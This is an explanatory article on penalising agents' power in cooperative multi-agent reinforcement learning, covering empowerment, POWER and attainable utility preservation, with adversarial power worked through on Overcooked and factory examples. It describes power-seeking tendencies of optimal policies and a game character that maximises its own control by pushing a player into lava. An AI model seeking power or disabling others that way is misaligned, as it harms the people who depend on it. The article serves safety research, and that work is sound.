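# Penalising agents' power in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

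## Why a cooperative team might limit its members' power

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, each a program that chooses actions, learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. Its test problems include swarms of small aircraft, traffic lights, voltage control in power grids and computer games. Training normally rewards the team only for doing the job. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) argued that this can leave a single agent able to ruin the result for everybody, and they proposed subtracting a measure of agents' power from the reward during training. Whether that improves teamwork depends on how power and teamwork are defined.

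### A kitchen with two cooks

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), and it has become one of the most popular tests of cooperating agents. Two cooks move around a small grid. They carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and take it to a serving station. Every delivered soup earns both cooks the same points, whoever carried it. These points are the task reward, meaning the reward before any bonus or penalty.

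The state consists of where the cooks stand, what they hold, and what is in the pot at a given moment. At each step, each cook picks one of six actions (move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with the object in front). The two cooks' actions together form one of 36 possible joint actions. The state and the joint action determine the next state and the reward, according to the rules of the kitchen. Both cooks see the whole kitchen. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) also covers the much harder case in which each agent sees only part of the state and must choose its actions based on its own history of observations.

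A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The cooks' two policies together make up the joint policy, and training searches for the one with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a soup worth 20 points that reaches the serving station 20 steps from now adds 20 × 0.99²⁰, or about 16.4. The value function V gives the expected return from any state s when both cooks follow the joint policy π:

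V(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here a is the joint action that π selects, R is the immediate reward, and P is the probability of reaching each possible next state s′. If the policy is random, we also average over its actions. A pot with two onions has produced no reward yet, but that state has a higher value than one with an empty pot. Learning algorithms estimate these values from experience and shift the policies towards actions that lead to better states.

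In game theory, a cook's policy is a best response if no other policy would earn that cook a higher return while the partner's policy stays fixed. Two policies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium. When the cooks share a reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because any change that helped one cook would help both. Poor joint policies can also be equilibria. Suppose a counter divides the kitchen so that only one cook can reach the onions and only the other can reach the plates. If neither ever works, neither can gain by starting alone.

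As long as both cooks follow their trained policies, they visit a limited set of states, called on-policy states. A deviation, which is an action that departs from a teammate's trained policy, can take the pair to states they never met in training. Li and Dennis call this off-policy behaviour, a term that elsewhere in reinforcement learning describes algorithms that learn from another policy's data. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the simplest Overcooked layout. When a human player left plates on several counters, trained agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, although they could still perform every step needed to make another soup.

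The same researchers then trained ten agents separately and swapped their partners. In the Counter Circuit layout, the average score fell from 163 with the training partner to 59 with a new one. When training episodes started from a wider range of states, the score with new partners rose to 140. Much of the loss had therefore come from unfamiliar states rather than incompatible plans. When a teammate deviates, its share of the work may be missing or spoilt, or the other agents may not have learned how to respond. Limiting power most directly addresses the first problem, while more varied training addresses the second, so their effects are hard to separate in an experiment that changes both at once.

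### How task reward can concentrate power

Li and Dennis illustrate their worry with a simplified example of a factory, where a group of agents turns raw material into finished goods through a fixed series of actions. Each agent can carry out the whole series alone, or the group can form an assembly line, which is faster because agents specialise and work in batches. But every agent on the line is a single point of failure, so production stops if any one of them stops.

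Suppose four agents make 2 items each per shift when working separately, 8 in all, and 12 when working as a line. If one agent breaks down, the separate workers still make 6 items, but the line makes none. If each agent independently has a probability q of breaking down for a whole shift, the line has the higher average output as long as q is below about 12.6 per cent. At 10 per cent, the line averages 7.9 items against 7.2 for the separate workers, but it produces nothing in roughly one shift out of three. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding empty shifts would therefore give up the line despite its higher average.

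Training on task reward does not involve this choice. The return is an average over what happens while everyone follows the current policies, so it barely reflects the damage that a teammate could do but does not do. In effect q is close to zero, and the line wins. Learning agents do deviate somewhat because they try out random actions, and there is evidence that this matters. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared three common training algorithms. MADDPG, which keeps adding noise to the agents' actions until the end of training, produced teams that withstood disturbed actions better than the other two, whose policies become more deterministic as they converge. Li, Mao and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that noise.

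Nash equilibrium offers no protection here, since it rules out only deviations that benefit the deviator. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives the example of a group at a bargaining table. If all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is an equilibrium and the best outcome for everyone, but a single departure reduces the payoff of those who stay from 2 to 0. Halpern calls a set of strategies t-immune if up to t deviators cannot make anyone else worse off. The bargaining table and the assembly line both fail this test at t = 1. The separate workers technically fail it too, because the shared output drops from 8 to 6. This suggests that a graded measure of power is more useful for such teams than a yes-or-no property.

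In a team with a shared reward, an agent that deviates also loses. Li and Dennis consider how an agent can still deviate because it breaks down, an attacker interferes with it, or its incentives change. They argue that a limit on power would reduce the damage whatever the cause.

Task reward often leads to this kind of division of labour, at least in the game Overcooked. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of cooks in 3,200 different kitchens and measured how far the two cooks' activities differed, from 0 (both do everything in the same proportions) to 1 (no overlap). About three quarters of the best-scoring pairs had a value of 0.5 or above, and nearly half were almost completely specialised.

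The researchers' explanation rests on how much faster the work would go if both cooks made whole soups side by side. They adapt Amdahl's Law, a formula from parallel computing. For two cooks it reduces to

S = 1 / Σ (fᵢ / sᵢ)

where fᵢ is the share of total time that subtask i takes, and sᵢ is 2 if both cooks can do that subtask at once and 1 if they cannot. Suppose that cooking takes 40 per cent of the time and there is only one pot. Then S = 1 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 1.4, and with a second pot it rises to 2. A low S leaves little to gain from working side by side, so splitting the job becomes attractive. The prediction held moderately well across the large set of kitchens, with a correlation of −0.49 between S and specialisation, and better (−0.67) in a smaller experiment on grids of equal size.

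As the number of possible states grew, the agents drifted towards specialist roles even where generalists would in theory have been more efficient. A team can therefore end up with specialists who make it both slower and more fragile than generalists would. However, the score compares only what the two cooks do, so it doesn't measure what happens when one of them stops. This matters because a specialist has less power if the other cook can reach the pot and take over the job.

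### What a penalty could target

"Power" can mean several things, and a penalty on one need not affect the others. The broadest meaning is an agent's control over its surroundings. The standard measure of this is empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013) defines as the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what it later senses. This definition need not involve teammates.

Li and Dennis use a narrower measure, adversarial power, which is the amount by which one hostile action by an agent could cut a teammate's return. An agent's adversarial power can differ from its control over its surroundings. In the kitchen, a cook with a large private room full of movable plates controls a good deal, but may be unable to affect the other cook's soup. A cook boxed in beside the only pot can spoil the soup by adding a wrong ingredient, which nobody can remove, even though that cook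 controls very little of the kitchen.

A third possible target is influence on a teammate's decisions. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues measure this in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) as the causal effect of one agent's action on what another agent does, and they add it to the reward instead of subtracting it. Such influence is different from power over reward. In the kitchen example, if one cook starts whichever recipe the other has begun, and the recipes give the same reward, the other cook influences that decision but has no power over the reward. A cook who puts the wrong ingredient in the pot loses the team a soup even if the partner carries on as before. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes a related distinction between agents that seek control over their own future states and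 agents that seek to steer others.

The penalty's drawbacks depend on which kind of power it targets. Cooks who work together must respond to each other, so penalising influence over decisions could remove the signals they need to divide the work. Penalising control over reward is more targeted, but may also rule out an efficient arrangement such as the assembly line. Penalising general control could restrict harmless actions.

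### Coordination and robustness

"Better teamwork" is also ambiguous, since it can mean better coordination or greater robustness. Coordination here means how well the agents' actions fit together, measured by task reward with the usual teammates. Robustness means how much of that reward survives when a teammate fails, errs or turns hostile. Li and colleagues define robustness as the expected return of a fixed joint policy, averaged over a set of disturbances, so the figure means little without a description of that set.

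In the factory example, switching from the assembly line to separate work lowers output from 12 to 8 when every agent is working, but raises it from 0 to 6 when one breaks down. The switch trades some coordination for robustness, and calling it simply an "improvement" would hide that tradeoff.

There is also reason to expect a power penalty to reduce coordination somewhat. Suppose training maximises the expected task return J minus a weight λ times power. If the agents would have found the joint policy with the highest J without the penalty, adding it can at most leave their task return unchanged. The penalty can raise task return only if ordinary training settles on a worse policy and the penalty happens to steer the agents away from it. The drift towards inefficient specialisation that Mieczkowski and colleagues observed shows that training can settle on a worse policy, but nothing in the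 penalty's definition guarantees that it would steer agents towards a better one.

Good coordination alone may not make a team robust enough to do without the penalty. Li and colleagues compared task reward with robustness in 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic control and power grids, with 13 kinds of disturbance. Teams with higher task reward also tended to be more robust under mild disturbances, but the link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Robustness to small disturbances of every agent was also a poor predictor of robustness to a large disturbance of one agent, such as the failure of a single teammate. Even in the tests that disturbed one agent's actions, the disturbing policy had a weight of only 0.2 in those actions, so an agent that stops altogether is a harsher case than any action disturbance they tried.

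Experiments therefore need to test whether penalising power raises the task reward a team earns when every agent follows its policy, and whether it preserves that reward when a teammate deviates. To measure the effect on coordination, they should compare agents trained with and without the penalty. To measure robustness, the same agents should then be tested with a teammate that departs from its policy. This second test should preferably include a group trained with faulty teammates but no penalty, since that group might do as well without any measure of power.

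## Empowerment, and what happens when it is penalised

A designer who wants to subtract an agent's power from its reward must first quantify that power. One candidate is empowerment, the measure of general control that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Most research since then has trained agents to increase it. *Empowerment* explains the appeal by noting that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open at the moment. A penalty on empowerment discourages an agent from keeping such options available, so its effect on a team depends on which options the agent gives up.

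### Measuring control in bits

The definition comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a random variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among eight outcomes has 3 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

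Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to switch a lamp on or off. The mutual information between the switch and the lamp is 1 bit if the switch always works and 0 if the wire is broken.

Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the highest value that any choice of input probabilities can give. Empowerment treats the world as a channel of this kind, with the agent's next n actions going in and the state it later senses coming out:

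Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

The maximum is over all probability distributions of action sequences starting from state s. An agent whose actions do not affect what it senses has an empowerment of 0.

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, so H(Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ) is 0 and the mutual information equals H(Sₙ). That entropy is highest when the agent reaches every possible state equally often, so empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach.

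An agent in a large room divided into square cells senses its own position and has five actions: move in one of four directions, or stay put. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Position | Cells within one step | Bits | Cells within two steps | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Against a wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |

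These figures describe what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from effective empowerment, the mutual information that the agent's current behaviour achieves. In the corner, an agent that picks its five actions at random stays in place three times out of five, because two of the moves run into walls, so its effective empowerment is 1.37 bits. It could reach the full 1.58 bits by staying in place only a third of the time. An agent that always takes the same action has an effective empowerment of 0 anywhere in the room.

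*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a more extreme case. An agent has 100 actions, and 99 of them lead to the same state while one leads to a different state. If it picks evenly among them, the mutual information is less than 0.1 bits. But its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose freely between two outcomes.

This difference matters more for a penalty than for a bonus. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that effective empowerment is a lower bound on empowerment. If training raises the bound, empowerment must be at least that high, but lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that empowerment falls. If training penalised effective empowerment, an agent could bring the penalty to zero by always taking the same action in a given state, which many fully trained policies do anyway. It would still have every option it had before,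 including any option to ruin the team's work.

A penalty that limits what agents could do therefore has to target empowerment itself, which is harder to compute because it requires finding the most informative behaviour from every state the agent visits. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes this as an inner maximisation problem that any estimate has to solve. Ji and colleagues knew of no earlier method that increased empowerment, rather than effective empowerment, at scale in complex continuous environments.

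### When the corner pays

Now suppose that training subtracts λ points for every bit, so the agent's reward at each step becomes r − λ · Eₙ(s). The agent earns 1 point per step for working at a spot in the open and nothing for standing in the corner. Ignoring the walk between them, the corner is the better place when

λ > (r_open − r_corner) / (E_open − E_corner)

With two-step empowerment, the gap between the two positions is 3.70 − 2.58, or about 1.12 bits, so the agent gives up working once λ exceeds 0.90 points per bit. With one-step empowerment, the gap is only 0.74 bits and the threshold rises to 1.36. If the agent could earn half a point per step in the corner, both thresholds would halve.

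Agents often face choices that don't affect the task reward, and then any λ above zero is enough to change what they do. A cook waiting for soup to finish earns the same reward wherever it stands, so it should wait in the corner, where it has less power, as long as it can get back in time. A small penalty can therefore change what agents do while they wait, but it takes a much larger one to stop them working.

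The effect of the number of steps, n, also depends on the size of the room. In an unlimited room, the gap in empowerment between an open position and the corner grows towards 2 bits as n increases, because the corner cuts off three quarters of the surrounding area. But in a room of 10 by 10 cells, an agent can get from any cell to any other within 18 steps, so at n = 18 every position has the same empowerment, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits, and the penalty no longer favours the corner. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) criticises empowerment penalties because the choice of horizon is arbitrary and the measure can change abruptly with it.

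### Other agents in the room

Teammates can reduce an agent's empowerment by getting in its way or by making the results of its actions less predictable. If a teammate randomly flips the switch 10 per cent of the time after the agent sets the lamp, the agent's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53. If the teammate flips it half the time, empowerment falls to 0, since the lamp's final state no longer depends on what the agent did. But if the agent can predict each flip, it can set the switch to the opposite position and recover the full bit.

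Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, simulated both effects. They first placed two agents on an 8-by-8 grid and varied the size of their bodies. Each agent sensed its own position and up to 6 bits of information about the other's. Agents with more information about each other had higher empowerment, but only when they could collide rather than pass through each other. Empowerment rose with body size up to a point, then fell once the agents collided so often that they could hardly move.

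In a second simulation, Capdepuy and colleagues varied the number of agents on a larger grid. Each agent sensed only how crowded its neighbourhood was. Empowerment peaked at an intermediate density, which they interpret as a trade-off between an agent's freedom and the constraints agents place on each other. The result at low densities depends on the sensor, because an agent that senses only crowding cannot detect its own movements when nobody is nearby. At high densities, the agents had no room to move.

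If agents were penalised for empowerment instead of rewarded for it, they could lower it either by spreading out until they no longer affect each other or by crowding together until none of them can move. The penalty alone gives no reason to expect that either behaviour would suit the task.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state, and its teammates' actions as interference on that channel. When there are two agents and each wants to control a single quantity, their formula reduces to

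E = ½ · log₂(1 + f²P / (σ² + g²Q))

Here f is how strongly the agent's own actions affect its state, P is the limit on how widely it can vary them, and σ² is the noise in its sensor. The teammate's actions affect the same state with strength g, and their limit is Q. If f²P = 15 and σ² = 1, the agent alone has 2 bits of empowerment. A teammate with g²Q = 4 reduces this to 1 bit.

With more quantities to control, each agent must also decide how to divide its effort between them, and the best division depends on what the other agents do. The researchers update the agents one at a time until their divisions form a Nash equilibrium.

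They then compared egoistic agents, which act to increase their own empowerment, with altruistic agents, which act to increase another's. In one simulation, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent turned the hinge of one pendulum. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and restrict the weaker one's movement. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright, although each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent had. When one agent was altruistic, the other got upright in many cases where it could not have done so alone.

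The second simulation modelled a flock of 125 agents. Under the standard rule of following their neighbours, the agents all ended up flying in almost the same direction, and their average empowerment fell as they lined up. Egoistic agents kept more empowerment by splitting into two streams that moved in opposite directions.

The flock results support a penalty, because lower empowerment goes with better coordination if the task requires all agents to fly the same way. The pendulum results suggest the opposite, since an agent helped its teammate by giving it more control. Neither simulation had a task reward, and Shah, Polani and colleagues leave adding one to future work.

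### Power as the ability to achieve goals

Empowerment counts the outcomes that an agent can bring about, regardless of whether they would be useful for anything. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, base their measure on goals instead. They write it as POWER, and it is an agent's average ability to achieve goals drawn from a distribution D:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

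In this formula, E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D, and V* is the return that the best policy for R would earn from state s. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't control where it starts. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

Suppose D gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that is stuck in one state forever gets that state's reward, so its POWER is ½. An agent that can go to either of two states and stay there will choose the better one, which is worth ⅔ on average. In the grid, an agent that values only its next step (γ close to 0) has a POWER of 5/6 in the open and 3/4 in a corner. As γ approaches 1, the difference disappears because a patient agent can walk to the best cell from anywhere.

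Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes smoothly with γ, so it avoids the sudden jumps that empowerment can make when its horizon changes. But the designer has to choose D. If D contains only the goal of being in one particular state, that state has the highest possible POWER, even if the agent can never leave it.

Stavrianos, in a post on the Alignment Forum about a project that Turner mentored, extends the definition to games with several players. The players' strategies σ take the place of the state:

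POWERᵢ(σ) = E[maxₐ E(rᵢ | a, σ)]

The outer average is over player i's possible goals, and the inner average is over what the other players do under σ. The formula gives the reward player i could expect from its best response, a, while the others keep following σ.

The main result is that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The first gets a point if the sides match, and the second gets a point if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player has a POWER of 1 because it always wins. The second also has a POWER of 1, because it could always win by switching to tails. Their POWER adds up to 2, although there is only one point to share. If both choose at random, neither can expect to do better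 than ½, so the sum is 1. As the players improve, they have fewer mistakes to exploit, and power becomes something one can gain only at the other's expense.

Power is not scarce in this way when players share a reward. Stavrianos suspects that each player's POWER would then be as high as possible, but does not prove it. The claim cannot be true of every set of strategies. If neither cook works in the divided kitchen, neither could earn anything by starting to work alone, so both have a POWER of 0. The claim is more plausible for teams that already play well.

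One reason for caution about penalising an agent's general ability to achieve goals is that its teammates also benefit from that ability while the agent follows its trained policy. The ability threatens them only if the agent deviates from that policy, and POWER does not distinguish between the two cases.

### The proposal to penalise influence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses subtracting an agent's own empowerment from its reward. The paper deals with accidents caused by a single agent rather than with teams. The penalty is meant to keep the agent out of positions where it could easily do damage. For example, we might prefer a cleaning robot not to bring a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there.

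They also explained why the idea would not work as it stands. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, which can differ greatly from how much it affects them. A button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes provides at most one bit of empowerment, the same as a light switch. But if somebody in the room writes down everything the agent does, the agent's empowerment is as high as possible, because the notes depend on every action. With five possible actions per step, notes on ten steps would provide 23 bits, compared with at most 6.64 for moving around a room of 100 cells.

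POWER does not automatically solve the problem with the button. If the homes with and without electricity are just two states with random rewards between 0 and 1, the button and the light switch again get the same value. Their values differ only if the designer chooses a D that gives more weight to the homes.

As in the example of the notes, a partner who watches the agent and adapts to it makes later events depend on what the agent did, which can increase the agent's empowerment. Penalising empowerment could discourage the agent from behaving in ways that its partner can easily follow.

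Amodei and colleagues add that penalising empowerment can encourage destruction. A robot next to an intact vase can reduce its empowerment by breaking the vase now, because that removes the option of breaking it later. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) repeats the warning and suggests minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. The agent would then be penalised for being able to smash the vase but not for being able to walk around it.

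Attainable utility preservation takes a different approach to the same problem. Turner and colleagues proposed it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), and it penalises changes in what the agent can achieve, whatever the current level. The designer picks some auxiliary goals and a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out, the agent's reward is then

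R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Scale(s)

Qᵢ is the return the agent could still get on auxiliary goal i after the action, and Scale(s) can be the total of those returns after the baseline action. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals and the baseline action is to do nothing. If the agent does nothing, it could get 4 on one goal and 6 on the other. If it breaks the vase, it could get 4 and 2. The change is 4 and the scale is 10, so the agent loses 0.4λ. The formula penalises losing an ability as much as gaining one, so the agent no longer benefits from breaking the vase or retreating into a corner.

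This makes attainable utility preservation safer than a penalty on empowerment, but it would do little about single points of failure. An agent that controls the only pot keeps that position whether it acts or waits, so it is hardly penalised for holding it. Doing nothing is also an awkward baseline for agents that depend on each other. Amodei and colleagues point out that stopping suddenly may be far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box, and the same is true for a worker on an assembly line.

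An agent's own power may not be what matters. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems should try to increase human power and distribute it fairly, and calls it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people's power rises along with its own. In a team, the corresponding question is whether an agent's options reduce those of its teammates.

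### Reducing somebody else's empowerment

If the penalty is part of a shared reward, agents may also try to reduce each other's empowerment. Suppose the team loses λ points for every bit of empowerment that each member has. Each agent can then increase the reward by restricting its teammates.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used this effect deliberately to create opponents for a computer game. In their dungeon game, a computer-controlled character looks three steps ahead and chooses the action with the highest value of

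0.5 · (its own empowerment) − 0.5 · (the player's empowerment) + 0.1 · (its influence on what the player senses)

The last term, a form of transfer empowerment, keeps the character close enough to affect the player. The formula has no term for attacking or winning.

When the character could only move, it walked up to the player and blocked its path. When it could also push, it pushed the player into lava and stopped it from getting out. Once it could heal the player too, it still pushed the player into the lava, but healed the player whenever the player was close to death. By then the player was too weak to escape, but the character could still control it, and that control added to the character's own empowerment. When Guckelsberger and colleagues put less weight on the character's own empowerment, the character let the player die.

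The character was hostile even when it sought little empowerment for itself. In another version, the researchers cut the weight on its own empowerment to 0.1 or less and doubled the weight on the player's. Given a ranged weapon, the character chased and shot the player. However, the study was exploratory, and the researchers described the behaviour they saw without measuring how often it occurred.

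In a cooperative team, the task reward discourages this sort of behaviour because disabling a useful teammate lowers the score, but an agent can still block a teammate that is waiting for the soup to cook without lowering it. The designer could avoid the problem by penalising each agent only for its own empowerment. The agents would then no longer have identical rewards, so the best joint policy for the team might not be an equilibrium.

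### Which options a team would lose

No published experiment appears to have subtracted agents' own empowerment from the reward of a cooperative team. The closest work, by Li and Dennis, penalises adversarial power instead. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) also studies cooperative teams, but it rewards transfer empowerment. Any claim about how an empowerment penalty would affect teamwork is therefore based on reasoning rather than experiments for now.

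Penalising empowerment might help for two reasons. Agents that can reach fewer states are less likely to put their partners in situations the partners never met in training, and such situations caused much of the loss that Gessler and colleagues measured when they swapped partners. An agent with few options may also have fewer ways to do damage if it turns hostile.

The main drawback is that agents may lose the ability to cover for each other. For example, suppose two cooks work in a kitchen split into halves of 6 cells each, with a door between them that either cook can lock permanently. The pot is built into the dividing wall, so one cook can put in onions from one side while the other takes out the soup and serves it from the other. When both are working, neither uses the door. With a long enough horizon, each cook can reach 12 cells if the door is open and 6 if it is locked, so its empowerment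 is 3.58 bits or 2.58 bits respectively. If each cook is penalised for its own empowerment, locking the door reduces its penalty by λ points per step.

Suppose the server is out of action for a fraction q of the time. If the door is open, the other cook can then do both jobs and earn r points per step. The open door is therefore worth q · r per step on average, and the cook does better by locking it if

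λ > q · r

With q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the penalty favours locking the door at any λ above 0.05. The agent in the open room stopped working only at λ = 0.90, so a penalty much too weak to interfere with the normal job could still remove the backup. If teammates never fail during training, q is zero and any penalty favours locking the door.

The same applies to other precautions, such as a cook waiting in a central position where it can reach any station. Agents penalised for empowerment give up unused options first, because doing so does not reduce the task reward, and a team's backup options are mostly unused while everyone is working.

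Ji and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this concern. For worlds with a finite number of states, they prove that empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to a new reward function, provided the distribution of possible reward functions favours no particular direction. When a teammate fails, the remaining agents face something a little like a new task, so reducing their empowerment weakens that guarantee. But Ji and colleagues also show that when the distribution does favour certain goals, or when states are continuous, a highly empowered state may offer little or no ability to adapt. Whether an agent can cover a teammate's job depends on whether it still has the particular options that the job needs.

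Locking the door also makes the team more dependent on each cook. The cook who adds the onions needs access to the pot, so it can still spoil the soup. The server can still stop all deliveries, and now nobody can take its place. Each cook's empowerment falls by one bit, but its power over the team's reward does not fall.

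## Power over a teammate's reward, and the penalised objective

Locking the door in the divided kitchen reduced each cook's empowerment, but both cooks could still ruin the soup. Li and Dennis instead penalise adversarial power, which directly measures this ability to do damage.

### One hostile action

Take two agents, i and j, in a team where everyone follows the joint policy π. The one-step adversarial power that j has over i in state s is

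power(i, j | s, π) = r + E[Uᵢ(s′)] − min over aⱼ of { r(aⱼ) + E[Uᵢ(s′(aⱼ))] }

Here r is i's reward for the current step, s′ is the next state, and Uᵢ is the task return i expects from s′ on. The terms with aⱼ are the same quantities when j takes action aⱼ instead of following its policy. We take the return i expects if everyone follows their policies. We then subtract the return i would expect if j now took the action that is worst for i, and everyone, including j, followed their policies from the next step on.

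Suppose a pot contains two onions, and the cooks can expect 60 more points if both follow their policies. One cook is standing next to the pot, holding a tomato. Dropping it in would spoil the soup and reduce the expected return to 40. If no other action would reduce the return further, that cook's power over its partner is 20.

Because power is measured in points, it reflects how much is at stake. The button that cuts off a million homes and the light switch had the same empowerment, but their adversarial power differs if the task reward depends on the homes. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) uses a relative scale, on which 1 means one player has complete control over another's welfare. Such a measure doesn't show whether that control is worth 1 point or 1,000, so it would be harder to weigh against task reward.

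Adversarial power is never negative, since j's worst action can't be better for i than what j does on average. It is zero if j's usual behaviour is already as harmful to i as possible, so an agent that sabotages its teammate at every step has no power over it by this definition.

Li and Dennis illustrate a similar case with a game in which two players choose X, Y or Z at the same time. The row player's payoff comes first:

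| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 3, −10 | 3, −9 | 3, −8 |
| **Y** | 2, −10 | 2, −9 | 2, −8 |
| **Z** | 1, −10 | 1, −9 | 1, −8 |

We can think of the column player as earning 0, 1 or 2 points from its own choice and then losing 10 because of the row player. But it loses those 10 points whichever row the row player picks, so the row player harms it without having any power over it. Li and Dennis compare this with the difficulty of defining blame.

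The restriction to one step matters more in practice. When the cook with the tomato is still across the room, the worst it can do in one step is move in an unhelpful direction. The definition assumes it then returns to its policy, so its power is close to zero, even though it could walk over and spoil the soup. Li and Dennis leave multi-step deviations to future work.

Adding up power over time can still capture the effect of a long breakdown. Suppose the factory's shift has 100 steps and the assembly line makes 12 items per shift. If a worker stops for one step, the team loses 0.12 items. Over 100 steps, that worker's power adds up to 12, which is what the team would lose if the worker were absent for the whole shift. For someone working separately, the total is 2, which also equals the loss from a whole-shift absence.

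The sum works here because every lost step reduces the reward by the same amount. It does not work for backups, because in the kitchen with the door, a server that deviates for one step is back at work on the next, so its partner has no need to take over. The measure therefore gives the cooks no reason either to lock the door or to keep it open.

### Subtracting power from the return

The power-regularised objective for agent i is its task return minus λ times the power that its teammates have over it:

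Uᵢ(π | s) = Uᵢ^task(π | s) − λ · Σₜ Pᵢ(sₜ)

The sum runs over the states that the team passes through from s onwards when everyone follows π. In a team of two, Pᵢ is simply the other agent's power over i. In a team of N, Li and Dennis use the average over the N − 1 teammates:

Pᵢ(s) = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σⱼ power(i, j | s, π)

Because the penalty is an average over teammates, it does not grow with the size of the team. If each teammate can reduce the agent's reward by 10 points, the penalty is the same with one teammate or nine, even though nine teammates create many more opportunities for something to go wrong.

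In the factory, each of an agent's three teammates has a total power of 12 if they form a line, and 2 if they work separately. The line is therefore worth 12 − 12λ and working separately is worth 8 − 2λ, so the agents prefer to work separately once λ exceeds 0.4. Summing the teammates' power instead of averaging it would lower this threshold to 0.13.

The Attack-Defense game is a simpler example, with only one step. Each player chooses X, Y or Z, and the rules are the same for both, so it is enough to list one agent's points:

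| The agent plays | Points if the other plays X | Points if the other plays Y | Points if the other plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Y** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Z** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X gives the highest reward as long as the other player doesn't attack by choosing Z. Y gives 2 points whatever the other player does. Z always leaves the attacker with nothing, so neither player has a reason to choose it, and both play X if they care only about task reward.

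Now suppose the other player plays X as expected. If the agent also plays X, it gets 3, but an attack would reduce this to 0, so the other player has a power of 3 over it. If the agent plays Y, an attack makes no difference and the other player has no power. The penalised returns are

X: 3 − 3λ

Y: 2

The agent prefers Y once λ exceeds 1/3. The value of X equals (1 − λ) · 3 + λ · 0, a weighted average of its normal and worst-case payoffs. In a one-step game, the agent therefore makes the same choice as it would if it maximised its expected payoff and an attack had probability λ.

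When both players defend, each earns 2 instead of 3, so the penalty reduces their joint task reward by a third. However, an agent that is attacked keeps 2 points instead of losing everything. This makes the players more robust, but no value of λ improves their coordination in this game, because they already earn the most they can without the penalty.

### After a teammate has failed

Choosing the joint policy with the best penalised return from the starting state covers every state that the team normally passes through. However, Li and Dennis show that this method would go wrong in states that the team reaches only after a deviation.

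From the starting state, the team's behaviour after a deviation affects the objective only through the penalty. Power is the normal return minus the return after the worst action, so the more task reward the team can earn after a deviation, the lower the penalty. The objective does not count the power that teammates would have from then on, so the best plan after a deviation is to pursue task reward alone.

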